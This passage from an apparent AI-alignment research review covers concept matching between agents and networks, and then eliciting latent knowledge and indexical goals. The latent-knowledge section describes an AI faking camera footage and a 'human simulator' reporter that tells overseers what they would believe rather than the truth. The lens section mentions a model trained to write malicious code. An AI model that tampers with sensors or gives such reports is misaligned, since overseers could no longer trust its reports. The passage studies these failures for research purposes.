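| Each word in full, no topic notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Filing the topic under all three words is a *perfect condensation*, because answering any question requires reading exactly as much information as the answer contains. This is possible because the topic can be determined from any single word and the three choices of word are independent given the topic. These are the same redundancy and mediation conditions as before, so the topic is also a natural latent over the three words.

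Eisenstat proved that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same data, their concepts correspond. For any set of tags, the notebook with those tags and all the more general notebooks above it together contain exactly the same information for both agents. When the condensations are imperfect, some information may end up in neighbouring notebooks, so recovering a concept may require a slightly larger collection.

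*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) connects the two theories. Every natural latent yields a simple condensation with one shared notebook and at most twice the error, so the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Conversely, for any group of observations, a good condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent that can be recovered from all but one of them together.

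Both theories assume that the agents have the same data, already divided into the same variables. Alice's natural latent carries over as long as the AI's latents explain how two parts of the data depend on each other, even if the AI's model is otherwise disorganized. Condensation also requires the AI to organize its knowledge efficiently. That rules out using the raw first half of the data as a latent, because the AI would have to read all of it to answer a question about the second half. With this stronger requirement, Eisenstat's theorem matches a whole system of general and specific concepts at once.

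According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation currently has the same feature, since it gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct.

### Data that doesn't divide neatly

Suppose two fair coins are flipped and a card records whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A variable that can be determined from each fact alone must be constant, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make the three facts independent, so they have no natural latent. They have no perfect condensation either. No notebook can be shared, so answering all three questions takes three bits, although the coins and the card together contain only two bits of information.

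A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier introduction to the theory, raised this kind of problem with the example of a dog described atom by atom. Natural latents capture information repeated across many parts of the data, so the commenter asked how the theory could handle information that exists only in the combination of parts. Grouping the data differently sometimes solves the problem. If the two coins form one part and the card forms the other, "match or no match" becomes an exact natural latent, because both parts determine it and nothing else connects them. Large pieces of a dog may well share information that single atoms don't. But the theorem assumes that the agents already agree on the grouping, and agents with different ontologies might group the data differently.

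*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses another hard case, the random walk. A walker takes 1,000 steps, each to the left or right at random. One agent summarizes the walk by the position after 500 steps and then adds positions in between. Another starts with the position after 450 steps. Both summaries work because, once you know where the walker was at some moment, the path before it and the path after it are independent. But the position after 450 steps leaves the position after 500 uncertain by about √50, or 7 steps. No single concept of the second agent matches the first agent's halfway position. Eisenstat expects that a few of the second agent's concepts together would nearly determine that position, which is weaker agreement than a one-to-one match.

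Eisenstat has also defined *almost perfect condensation*, whose conditions are looser than those for perfect condensation, although he considers them still too strict for cases like the random walk. Among other things, a concept must be recoverable from enough of the observations it concerns, but not necessarily from each one. Under these conditions, he expects a theorem that matches concepts one to one when they are sufficiently distinct, and in small groups when they aren't. His example uses the biases of dice, but he says he would like less artificial ones. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a cost close to the minimum implies the recovery and independence conditions. The converse requires a stronger recovery condition.

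Demski's more general reservation is that condensation counts the cost of fetching information but ignores the computation needed to use it. When a commenter asked why the theory should give any hope of reading an AI's concepts, Demski answered that it provides some evidence that different minds will organize the same problem similarly, because they provably do under certain conditions. The commenter remained pessimistic about mathematical theories of this kind, saying that they tend to rely on questionable assumptions and leave out something as important as computation. Kirchner has calculated condensation costs for concepts taken from small language models, but hasn't tested whether two good representations of the same data agree.

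## Finding human concepts inside trained networks

Theorems can show that two models must share a concept under certain conditions, but only experiments can show whether trained networks actually do. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called a representation, and researchers can compare how different networks represent the same things.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that the representations learned by different neural networks are converging. The paper collects earlier examples and then compares vision models with language models. As the models get larger, the distances between items in the two kinds of model become more similar. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms.

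### How much of the convergence is real

One way to measure agreement between a vision model and a language model is to compare which items each represents as similar. Researchers can take, for example, 1,001 photographs with captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the vision model represents as most similar, and the ten whose captions the language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption. They then count how many items are on both lists. If the two models had nothing in common, the lists would overlap by 10/1,000, or 1%, on average. This is a local measure because it compares only near neighbours, while global measures compare the relationships between all the items at once.

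*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a network's size can inflate these scores. On common global measures, two unrelated networks score higher by chance when each representation has more values relative to the number of items compared. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance. Larger networks could therefore seem to converge without having more in common.

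To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each photograph was matched with the wrong caption. They recalculated the score many times, repeating the search over layers each time, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the global convergence disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match.

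*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of local and global measures have mixed differences in scale with differences in sensitivity to geometry. Local measures depend on which items are related, while global ones also depend on the geometry of the representation. A low global score might therefore reflect a difference in geometry rather than a lack of large-scale agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers haven't agreed on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

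Agreement between two networks about which inputs are neighbours is fairly weak evidence that a goal could carry over from one to the other. Both might place a real diamond next to a good fake, which wouldn't help an AI that has to guard the real one. Most of the evidence also concerns still images and text, while a planning AI needs a model of what its actions will cause. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for such models.

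### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Successfully translating one network's representations into another's would be stronger evidence than a similarity score. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Different embedding models usually produce incompatible lists. The paper's method, vec2vec, learned to translate between two models from a million passages embedded by each, with no passage embedded by both.

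Vec2vec converts each embedding into a shared format and then into the other model's format. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them hard to distinguish. This alone could match passages about cooking with passages about football, as long as the translated embeddings had the right overall distribution. Training therefore also requires that translating an embedding to the other model's format and back returns roughly the original, and that translation preserves how similar passages are to one another. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement for one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

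They tested the translator on new passages in groups of 8,192, checking whether each translated embedding was closest to the other model's embedding of the same passage. Translations from the Granite model to the GTR model passed this test 99% of the time, and the lowest rate for any pair of text models was 82%. Some of these results are less impressive than they look, because embeddings from models built on the same base network often matched almost perfectly without translation. Untranslated embeddings from models with different base networks almost never matched.

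The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the share of correct matches between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the share ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

One of their experiments resembles ontology identification. They took embeddings of medical records from a model they treated as unknown, translated them into the format of a known model, and looked for the disease descriptions whose embeddings in the known model were closest to the translated records. When they translated from Granite to a model called Stella, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 27% of records, compared with 4% without translation and 96% when Stella embedded the records itself. The translation therefore carried over some medical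 meaning but lost most of it. Both models had learned from human writing, so the experiment can't show whether a network that learned in some other way would have the same concepts.

### Chess concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its concepts can't have come from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. This is better evidence for shared concepts than any comparison of networks trained on human data, although people and AlphaZero play by the same rules and have the same goal.

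Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the space of the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so they compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction that satisfied

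v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity in a worse one. If the preferred line gives the pieces more freedom, for example, a direction that measures freedom would satisfy the condition. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it was novel, meaning that it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and teachable, meaning that another AI system learned to play the relevant positions faster after seeing examples of it. In one example, White has a strong attack on the black king. Most players would continue it by taking on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept as, roughly, piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and say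 that such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the results:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles seen in total |
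|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so they gained about five, three, two and one extra correct answers. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Some concepts didn't transfer. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material before the lesson, but missed its move in a later puzzle about the same idea.

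The study shows that a network can have useful concepts that experts lack and that experts can learn some of them. It doesn't show what proportion of such concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the ones that another AI system couldn't learn. Winning at chess is also easy to check, like washing dishes in Taylor's example, but people might be unable to tell whether a thirty-year plan for Alice's meals was good for her if it relied on unfamiliar concepts.

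### Words that a language model is ready to say

Researchers can also look directly for human words in a language model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, it calculates the average

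J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where *h* is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model's next word can be read. The average runs over positions in a thousand texts, so it captures a general readiness to say a word and not the way one text happens to use it. Applying J to the activity at any point gives a ranked list of words.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" component with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they asked the model to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

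Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that the lens could express in a few words, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then tried to change which item the model was representing, using each part separately. The small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while the remainder did so in 5%. What the model can report therefore depends mostly on a small fraction of its internal activity.

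A model can use information that the lens doesn't show. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked what part of speech came next. The model used the same grammatical fact both times, but put it into a reportable form only when it had to name the part of speech. Searching inside a security system for the word "tampering" could likewise miss information about tampering that the system is using.

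The lens can reveal concepts that don't appear in a model's output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". However, it only covers concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, though extensions cover some phrases. A concept with no name, like AlphaZero's queen manoeuvre, might not show up.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

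Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the video so far and a possible plan to predict what the cameras will show next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people, so it might choose one that fakes the video, as in the webcam problem. To predict the fake footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the predictor to report facts like this, which it uses but which don't appear on screen.

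Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a second part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on cases they fully understand and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases. A reporter that does so is a *direct translator*, which finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

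| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get every answer right, so the data favours neither. Adding cases like the third makes things worse, because the labels come from people who have been fooled. Suppose a training set has 1,000 videos, and people are wrong about ten of them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training favours the simulator. Collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

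Finding human concepts inside a trained network is a practical form of ontology identification. In the simplest version, the predictor and the person each have a network of variables that influence one another. The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has one for what is at each point in space. The direct translator needs a function from the predictor's variables to the person's. An AI that had to report whether Alice was eating well would need a similar function for meals.

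### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues tested each idea by trying to describe a situation in which it would fail. They counted any coherent example, even an unlikely one, as a failure because they wanted a method that would still work for very capable systems. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

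One idea is to let a person operate the vault, tamper with the cameras and label the results, since the operator knows what happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would miss some of the tricks and be penalized. But a reporter could pass this test by imitating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

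People could use AI assistants to learn the missing physics, but training a network to make good predictions may take far less computation than discovering and explaining what it has learned. People could also adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no variable for the diamond, and then they could label only the video itself.

Another approach is to penalize some feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. This can favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the simulator's size doesn't depend on the predictor, whereas translation can get more complicated as the predictor grows. If the simulator always takes a million parameters, and translation takes 100,000 for a small predictor but ten million for a huge one, then the penalty favours the simulator when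 the AI is most capable.

Training could instead require the reporter to answer early in the predictor's calculation, before the predictor has worked out what the final video will show. But suppose a thief fakes the video first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor represents the fake video, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. The human simulator can therefore answer sooner than the direct translator.

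Penalizing the time a reporter spends computing looked more promising. The predictor has already done much of the computation a direct translator needs, whereas a simulator has to reason through the human model. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that this penalty would favor honesty on some training set. In 2021, they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) later took the problem from thought experiments to experiments on trained language models. Unlike the original reporter, the Jacobian lens doesn't learn from human judgements about what is true, so it can't learn to copy their mistakes. But it shows the words a model is ready to output, and language models learn to produce words from human text. If "diamond" appears in the lens, the model may represent a diamond in the room, or only that people would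 describe the scene that way. Researchers could recognize "secretly" and "trick" as signs of malicious code because they had trained the model to write it. They couldn't check their interpretation this way in a case that had fooled them too.

### What a safe method would have to know

A write-up posted in response to Christiano and colleagues' report argues that a fully automatic solution would do more than seems possible. It starts with a yes-or-no question and an easy set of cases that people always answer correctly. Then it makes three assumptions:

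- The method is safe, so it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
- The method generalizes, so it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
- Developers can keep finding predictors whose internal calculations contain enough information for the next step.

Since every new "yes" is certain to be right, developers can add it to the labelled data and run the method again. Suppose people can label 100 cases out of 1,000, and the true answer is "yes" for 300 of the others. Each round finds at least one more of those 300, so the method finds them all within 300 rounds, and the answer to every remaining case is "no". The write-up doesn't prove that the process would answer every case in more realistic sets.

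Suppose a robotic surgeon has turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, and the question is whether the dog is healthy. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its body can't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. According to the write-up, a method can treat the two cases differently only if it has information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds. Similarly, a method that answered "Will this plan harm a person?" in every case would have to determine whether chimpanzees count as persons, which is partly a moral question. The labels covered only plain facts, so it is unclear where the method could have learned the answer. The write-up concludes, from an informal argument and not a proof, that no automatic method can meet these requirements using a limited set of easy cases.

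One commenter replied that the true labelling doesn't have to cover every case. If someone takes a diamond apart and reassembles it from the same atoms, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. The reporter can call such cases ambiguous, and the AI can choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. Another commenter pointed out that the argument starts with clear questions, but its conclusion is about unclear ones. If we leave out the unclear cases, the repeated process stops once it has found every clear "yes", without having to classify chimpanzees.

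The write-up answers this reply by arguing that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values. The mirror-image dog supports that point, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the case. But avoiding a wrong "yes" takes less knowledge than classifying every case correctly. A cautious reporter could refuse to call the dog healthy simply because the surgery was unlike anything in its training data. It would also refuse to approve many harmless plans, including the mirror-image diamond, so its developers would give up some usefulness for safety.

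## Goals that refer to the one who holds them

Suppose the developers of Alice's AI had a reporter that answered every factual question honestly and in human terms. They could use it to find out whether, when and where each person on Earth had eaten. They still wouldn't know what would satisfy "I want enough to eat" until they knew who had said it.

The best-known examples of this gap concern beliefs. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each trip. When he finally realized that the torn sack was his own, he stopped and straightened it.

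The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry," which brings "I" back in. Any other description of him has the same problem. A belief about the right man isn't enough either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees himself without recognizing himself. He points at the reflection and says, truly, "He is making a mess," but he speeds up to catch the man instead of stopping.

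The philosopher David Lewis (1979) gives a purer case in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods inhabit the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is, so it is possible to know every fact about the world without knowing one's own place in it. Lewis compares a complete description of the world to a map with no dot marking its own location. The map is accurate, but readers can't use it to find out where they are.

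Lewis argues that each god still wouldn't know which mountain he lives on even if he were told which possible world is real. This is his reply to the objection that the gods are missing a fact after all, since there may be a second possible world exactly like theirs except that the gods have traded places, and they may not know which of the two is real.

Some philosophers deny that these cases raise a special problem. Cappelen and Dever set out in a 2013 book to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes that line but sides with Perry. Others see only another instance of Frege's puzzle, in which someone believes that the evening star is bright but denies that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can resolve a Frege case but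 can't by itself resolve a case like Perry's. The example of the gods supports this reply, since they have all the objective information there is. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still holds that some indexicals are essential in the sense he meant in 1979. The dispute matters less for stating goals than for the theory of belief, because a designer has to settle which person a goal is about even if "I" is just one more way of thinking about a person.

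### Centred worlds

Lewis applies the same reasoning to desire and discusses a case from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a dog is chasing a cat that wants to get onto a roof. One could describe what the cat wants as the set of possible worlds in which it is on the roof. But some worlds contain two very similar cats, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. Such a world seems to belong both to what the cat wants and to what it fears.

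Quine suggested marking a point in each possible world. The cat wants the worlds whose marked point lies in a cat on a roof, and fears those whose marked point lies in a cat in a dog's jaws. A world marked this way is called a *centred world*. Lewis points out that it works better to mark an inhabitant than a point, in case two cats could occupy the same place. If a goal also depends on the time, the centre has to mark both an individual and a moment.

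An ordinary utility function gives a number U(w) to each world *w*. A utility function over centred worlds gives a number U(w, c) to each pair of a world and a centre *c* in it. A goal is indexical if changing *c* alone can change U. In other words, some world *w* contains two centres, c₁ and c₂, such that

U(w, c₁) ≠ U(w, c₂)

In the world with two cats, U might be 1 from the position of the cat on the roof and 0 from the position of the cat in the dog's jaws. By contrast, a crusader's goal of a world without avoidable misery isn't indexical, because the crusader's function has the same value from every inhabitant's position in a given world.

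Lewis thinks that decision theory hardly changes when we replace worlds with centred worlds. The expected utility of an action *a* becomes

EU(a) = Σ P(w, c | a) × U(w, c)

The case of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, shows why the centres are needed. He knows that he is either in Stanford's main library, where the way out is downstairs, or on a lower floor of the Widener library, where it is upstairs. He has also read that each building contains a lost amnesiac. In the world where both men go down, U is 1 if Lingens is the Stanford man, who gets out, and 0 if he is the Widener man, who stays lost. A function of worlds alone would have to give this world a single number, and neither 1 nor 0 would be right. With centres, U can take both values, so if Lingens is 70% sure that he is at Stanford, going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has 0.3.

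An indexical goal need not affect anything its holder does. Lewis imagines that the two gods like their world exactly as it is, and that neither cares which god he is. If one of them started wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting any additional fact to be true. His U would now depend on *c*. Since he can't change which god he is, he would go on acting as before.

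### A particular thing, a description and oneself

Philosophers use Latin terms for three ways a goal can refer to someone. The writer Goetz illustrates the first two with Jamal, who says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. Jamal may love a particular woman whom he happens to consider the prettiest. His goal then refers to her *de re* ("about the thing"), and he will still want to marry her if someone prettier moves in. Or he may care about status and want to marry whoever is prettiest. His goal is then *de dicto* ("about what is said"), and a prettier newcomer could replace the woman he has in mind.

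Either way, Jamal wants to be the bridegroom himself. This part of his goal is *de se* ("about oneself"). Reading that a man named Jamal had married her would not satisfy him unless he knew that he was that man.

Goetz's *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* raises the question of what happens when someone copies human values into an AI and those values contain references of this last kind. Suppose an AI observes that people try to prevent human suffering, and adopts the goal it thinks they have:

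| How the AI reads the goal | What people care about | What the AI would care about |
|---|---|---|
| De re | These particular beings, humans | Humans |
| De dicto | Whatever fits a certain description | Whatever fits it, perhaps including AIs |
| De se | Their own kind | AIs |

All three readings are consistent with the same human behaviour as long as only humans fit the description. Goetz thinks the de se reading is the most likely, because it would be a strange coincidence if people had looked over all the species on Earth and happened to choose their own.

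The coincidence shows only that something indexical helped produce the concern, which may since have become de re. New parents, for example, become attached to the baby they are looking after. If they later learn that the hospital swapped two babies, many would still love the child they raised. They became attached because the child was in their care, but the attachment is now to that particular child.

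### Indexical goals and selfish ones

People easily confuse indexical goals with selfish ones. A mother who wants her children to do well isn't being selfish, but her goal is indexical because U(w, c) depends on how *c*'s children are doing. Another mother with the same rule would rank the same worlds differently. Sharing the rule can even make the two mothers compete for a single school place, whereas two crusaders who share a goal have no reason to compete over it.

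An agent can also promote one person's interests without having an indexical goal. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* described an agent whose utility function U refers to a particular individual's welfare. Another commenter asked whether the agent has to be that individual, since it could be a device in the person's backpack. If U describes the person in full, its value stays the same when the centre moves from the person to the backpack.

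### "Me" and "now"

Lewis wrote his paper a few days before he was due to finish a round of graduate admissions. He expected to sit by the fire afterwards and think "Thank goodness that's over". He would be pleased because he was living after the chore, not because it took place on certain dates, which he had known while he was still working on it.

Perry doubts that "I" and "now" can replace each other, but the two together may be able to replace other indexicals. For example, "That is Gilmore Lake" might mean "What I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake".

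A person whose goals refer to "now" can change plans without learning anything new. Suppose someone has to do a chore by Wednesday and gives today's discomfort twice the weight of any other day's. The chore will cause 2 units of discomfort if done on Monday, 3 on Tuesday or 4 on Wednesday. On Monday the weighted values are 4, 3 and 4, so the person plans to do it on Tuesday. On Tuesday, "today" refers to Tuesday, so the same rule doubles that day's discomfort to 6 while Wednesday's stays at 4, and the person puts the chore off again.

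A belief about "now" is different from a goal about "now". Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting he knows starts at noon. At noon he is still in his office, and he gets up only when he realizes it is noon *now*. This new belief makes him act, but his goal is still to be at the meeting at noon.

### Not knowing who one is

Having an indexical goal is also separate from being uncertain about who or where one is. All four combinations are possible:

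| | Knows who and where they are | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| U ignores the centre | A crusader against misery | The two gods, who don't care which of them they are |
| U depends on the centre | A mother who wants her children to do well | Lingens, who wants to get out |

Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* gives another example of uncertainty without an indexical goal. Someone copies an agent while it sleeps, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms. Each room has three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The agent's goal is that at least one of the two gets an effective vaccine.

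Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one. The original and the copy are in the same situation, so they press the same button. If they both press A, they both get vaccine A, with a 50% chance that nobody is protected. If they both press C, one of them is certain to be protected, so they should press C. An agent that wanted only to be protected *itself* would have no reason to prefer C, since every button gives it a 50% chance of protection.

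Dai used the game to question a standard assumption of decision theory, the Axiom of Independence. According to this axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to one between Y and Z with the same odds. This lets an agent evaluate each possibility separately and then weight it by its probability. In the game, however, "I get vaccine A" cannot be evaluated separately, because it is useful if the other copy gets B and useless if the other copy also gets A. Dai considered describing what happens to both copies, but then each button has the same result whoever the agent is, so the probability of being the original does not affect the decision. He concluded that people who argue about such probabilities may not know exactly what they are arguing about.

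One commenter replied that the agent could treat each location as a different state of the world and calculate as usual. Dai answered that a single world can contain both copies. Another commenter turned the example into a game between two people in numbered rooms, who each win $100 if they press buttons for different numbers, and saw nothing puzzling in it. Dai responded that the solution to that game never uses the probability of being in either room.

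He is right about these games, but in them the players act alike or coordinate, and the goal doesn't favour either player. Neither condition holds for Lingens's decision, and his 70% confidence that he was at Stanford determined which way he should go.

### An agent that someone is about to copy

In the discussion of his post on selfish values, Dai describes copies that, unlike those in the vaccine game, don't care about each other. Someone is about to copy an egoist, an agent that cares only about its own pleasure. After the copying, one of the two successors will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

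| | Chooser keeps 1 unit | Chooser gives 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of the chooser | 1 | 0 |
| Pleasure of the other successor | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

Before the copying, both successors are the egoist's future selves, so it cares about their total pleasure and wants the chooser to give. Afterwards, the chooser is an egoist that feels only its own pleasure. It gets 1 unit by keeping and 0 by giving, so it keeps the unit. The earlier agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to bind its successors, for example by rewriting itself into an agent that will give. Binding raises the total from 1 to 2, so it would be worth doing even if it meant losing any amount below 1 unit.

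The egoist has the same utility function, U(w, c), before and after the copying. It measures the pleasure, from the moment of *c* onward, of everyone who is a later stage of *c*. Before the copying, that includes both successors. Afterwards, each successor counts only itself. To make both successors keep its own ranking of worlds, the earlier agent would replace U(w, c) with U(w, c₀), where c₀ is itself just before the copying. Because the centre c₀ is fixed, the new function is not indexical, and both successors rank worlds in the same way.

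The agent might not care equally about both successors. Suppose it regards only the successor in the original body as its future self. If that successor is the chooser, the earlier agent and the successor both want the successor to keep the unit, so there is no conflict. If the other successor is the chooser, the earlier agent wants it to give the unit, but that successor wants to keep it, so the earlier agent still has a reason to bind the chooser.

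The result is less clear if both successors choose. They get 2 units each if both give and 1 each if both keep. But each gets 1 unit more by keeping, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Identical successors might reason that they will choose alike, and so give without being forced to, but a lone chooser can't reason this way.

### Whether selfish values survive reflection

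A person can't be born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain, so Dai asks how human selfishness could work. He considers three designs for a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions, as AIXI's does.
- Its utility depends on the world, and the function contains a detailed description of the agent and never changes.
- Its utility depends on the world but changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

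The agent with a built-in description has no reason to change its values, but humans can't have started out that way. According to Dai, the other two designs are not reflectively consistent, which means that such agents would want to replace their own way of making decisions. His first evidence was a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails, and gives you $10,000 if the coin lands heads and it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100. Dai's perception-based and learning agents would both refuse to pay then, though before the toss they would have wanted to be agents that pay.

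Many readers don't accept that refusing to pay is a mistake. A commenter on Dai's post about the Axiom of Independence argued that you should keep the $100 because the game is over by then. When someone asked whether this was the only objection to the perception-based design, Dai offered the copying case as an objection that might be easier to accept. It is more persuasive because the other successor exists, whereas the $10,000 would be paid only in a possibility that didn't happen.

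Another commenter thought that a brain could refer to its owner without describing them, just as a number that gives a position in a computer's files picks out the right data as long as it stays on that computer. Self-concern could work the same way, by pointing at whatever body the brain is in. This plausibly explains how people come to be selfish without a built-in description of themselves. It doesn't make selfishness stable, though, because copying the agent produces two pointers to different individuals.

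There is a good case for treating indexical values as basic. Lewis's framework can express every non-indexical goal as a function that ignores *c*, but a function of worlds alone can't express what Lingens wants. Selfishness also has an obvious source in the body. One of Dai's readers said that people are "only plumbed into" their own nervous systems, so selfishness is easier to explain than concern about pain they can't feel. Another reader argued that if agents started with random preferences and could affect one another's survival, the survivors would mostly be selfish. Dai already assumed that evolution had made people selfish, if they are. He wanted to know how selfishness works as a way of making decisions, and what that implies about what our values are or should be.

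A different reader wondered whether people are really selfish, or whether they hold an unstated false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If so, correcting the belief would remove the selfishness. It may be impossible to tell which is true from behaviour, just as AIXI-atomic's choices couldn't show whether it disbelieved in quantum worlds or was indifferent to them. The reader suspected that even evidence from neuroscience wouldn't settle the question without a moral judgement. Lewis's example of the gods shows that indexical desires don't have to rest on such an error. A god who knew every fact about his world, including how real the other god's experiences were, could still want to be the one on the tallest mountain.

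If an AI with the third design discovered that its selfish values were unstable, Dai thinks it would freeze them by turning into an agent with a fixed copy of its current values. A person who made the same discovery might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and rewind them to an earlier state. If they rewound to the time before their first observation, they would stop being selfish and care about everyone. Dai also mentions keeping the unstable values, perhaps because people don't want their way of making decisions to be too alien.

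In the copying case, the result depends on when the agent freezes its values. If it does so before the copying, the chooser will give away 2 units, but if the chooser freezes its own values afterwards, it will keep its 1 unit for good. The chooser would lose that unit by rewinding its values to the time before the copying, and its present goal gives it no reason to accept that. The instability therefore gives the earlier agent a reason to bind the later one, but it doesn't show that the later agent is mistaken. That would take a further argument that the earlier point of view has some authority over the later one. Dai doesn't claim to have such an argument, and he suspects that selfishness raises as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

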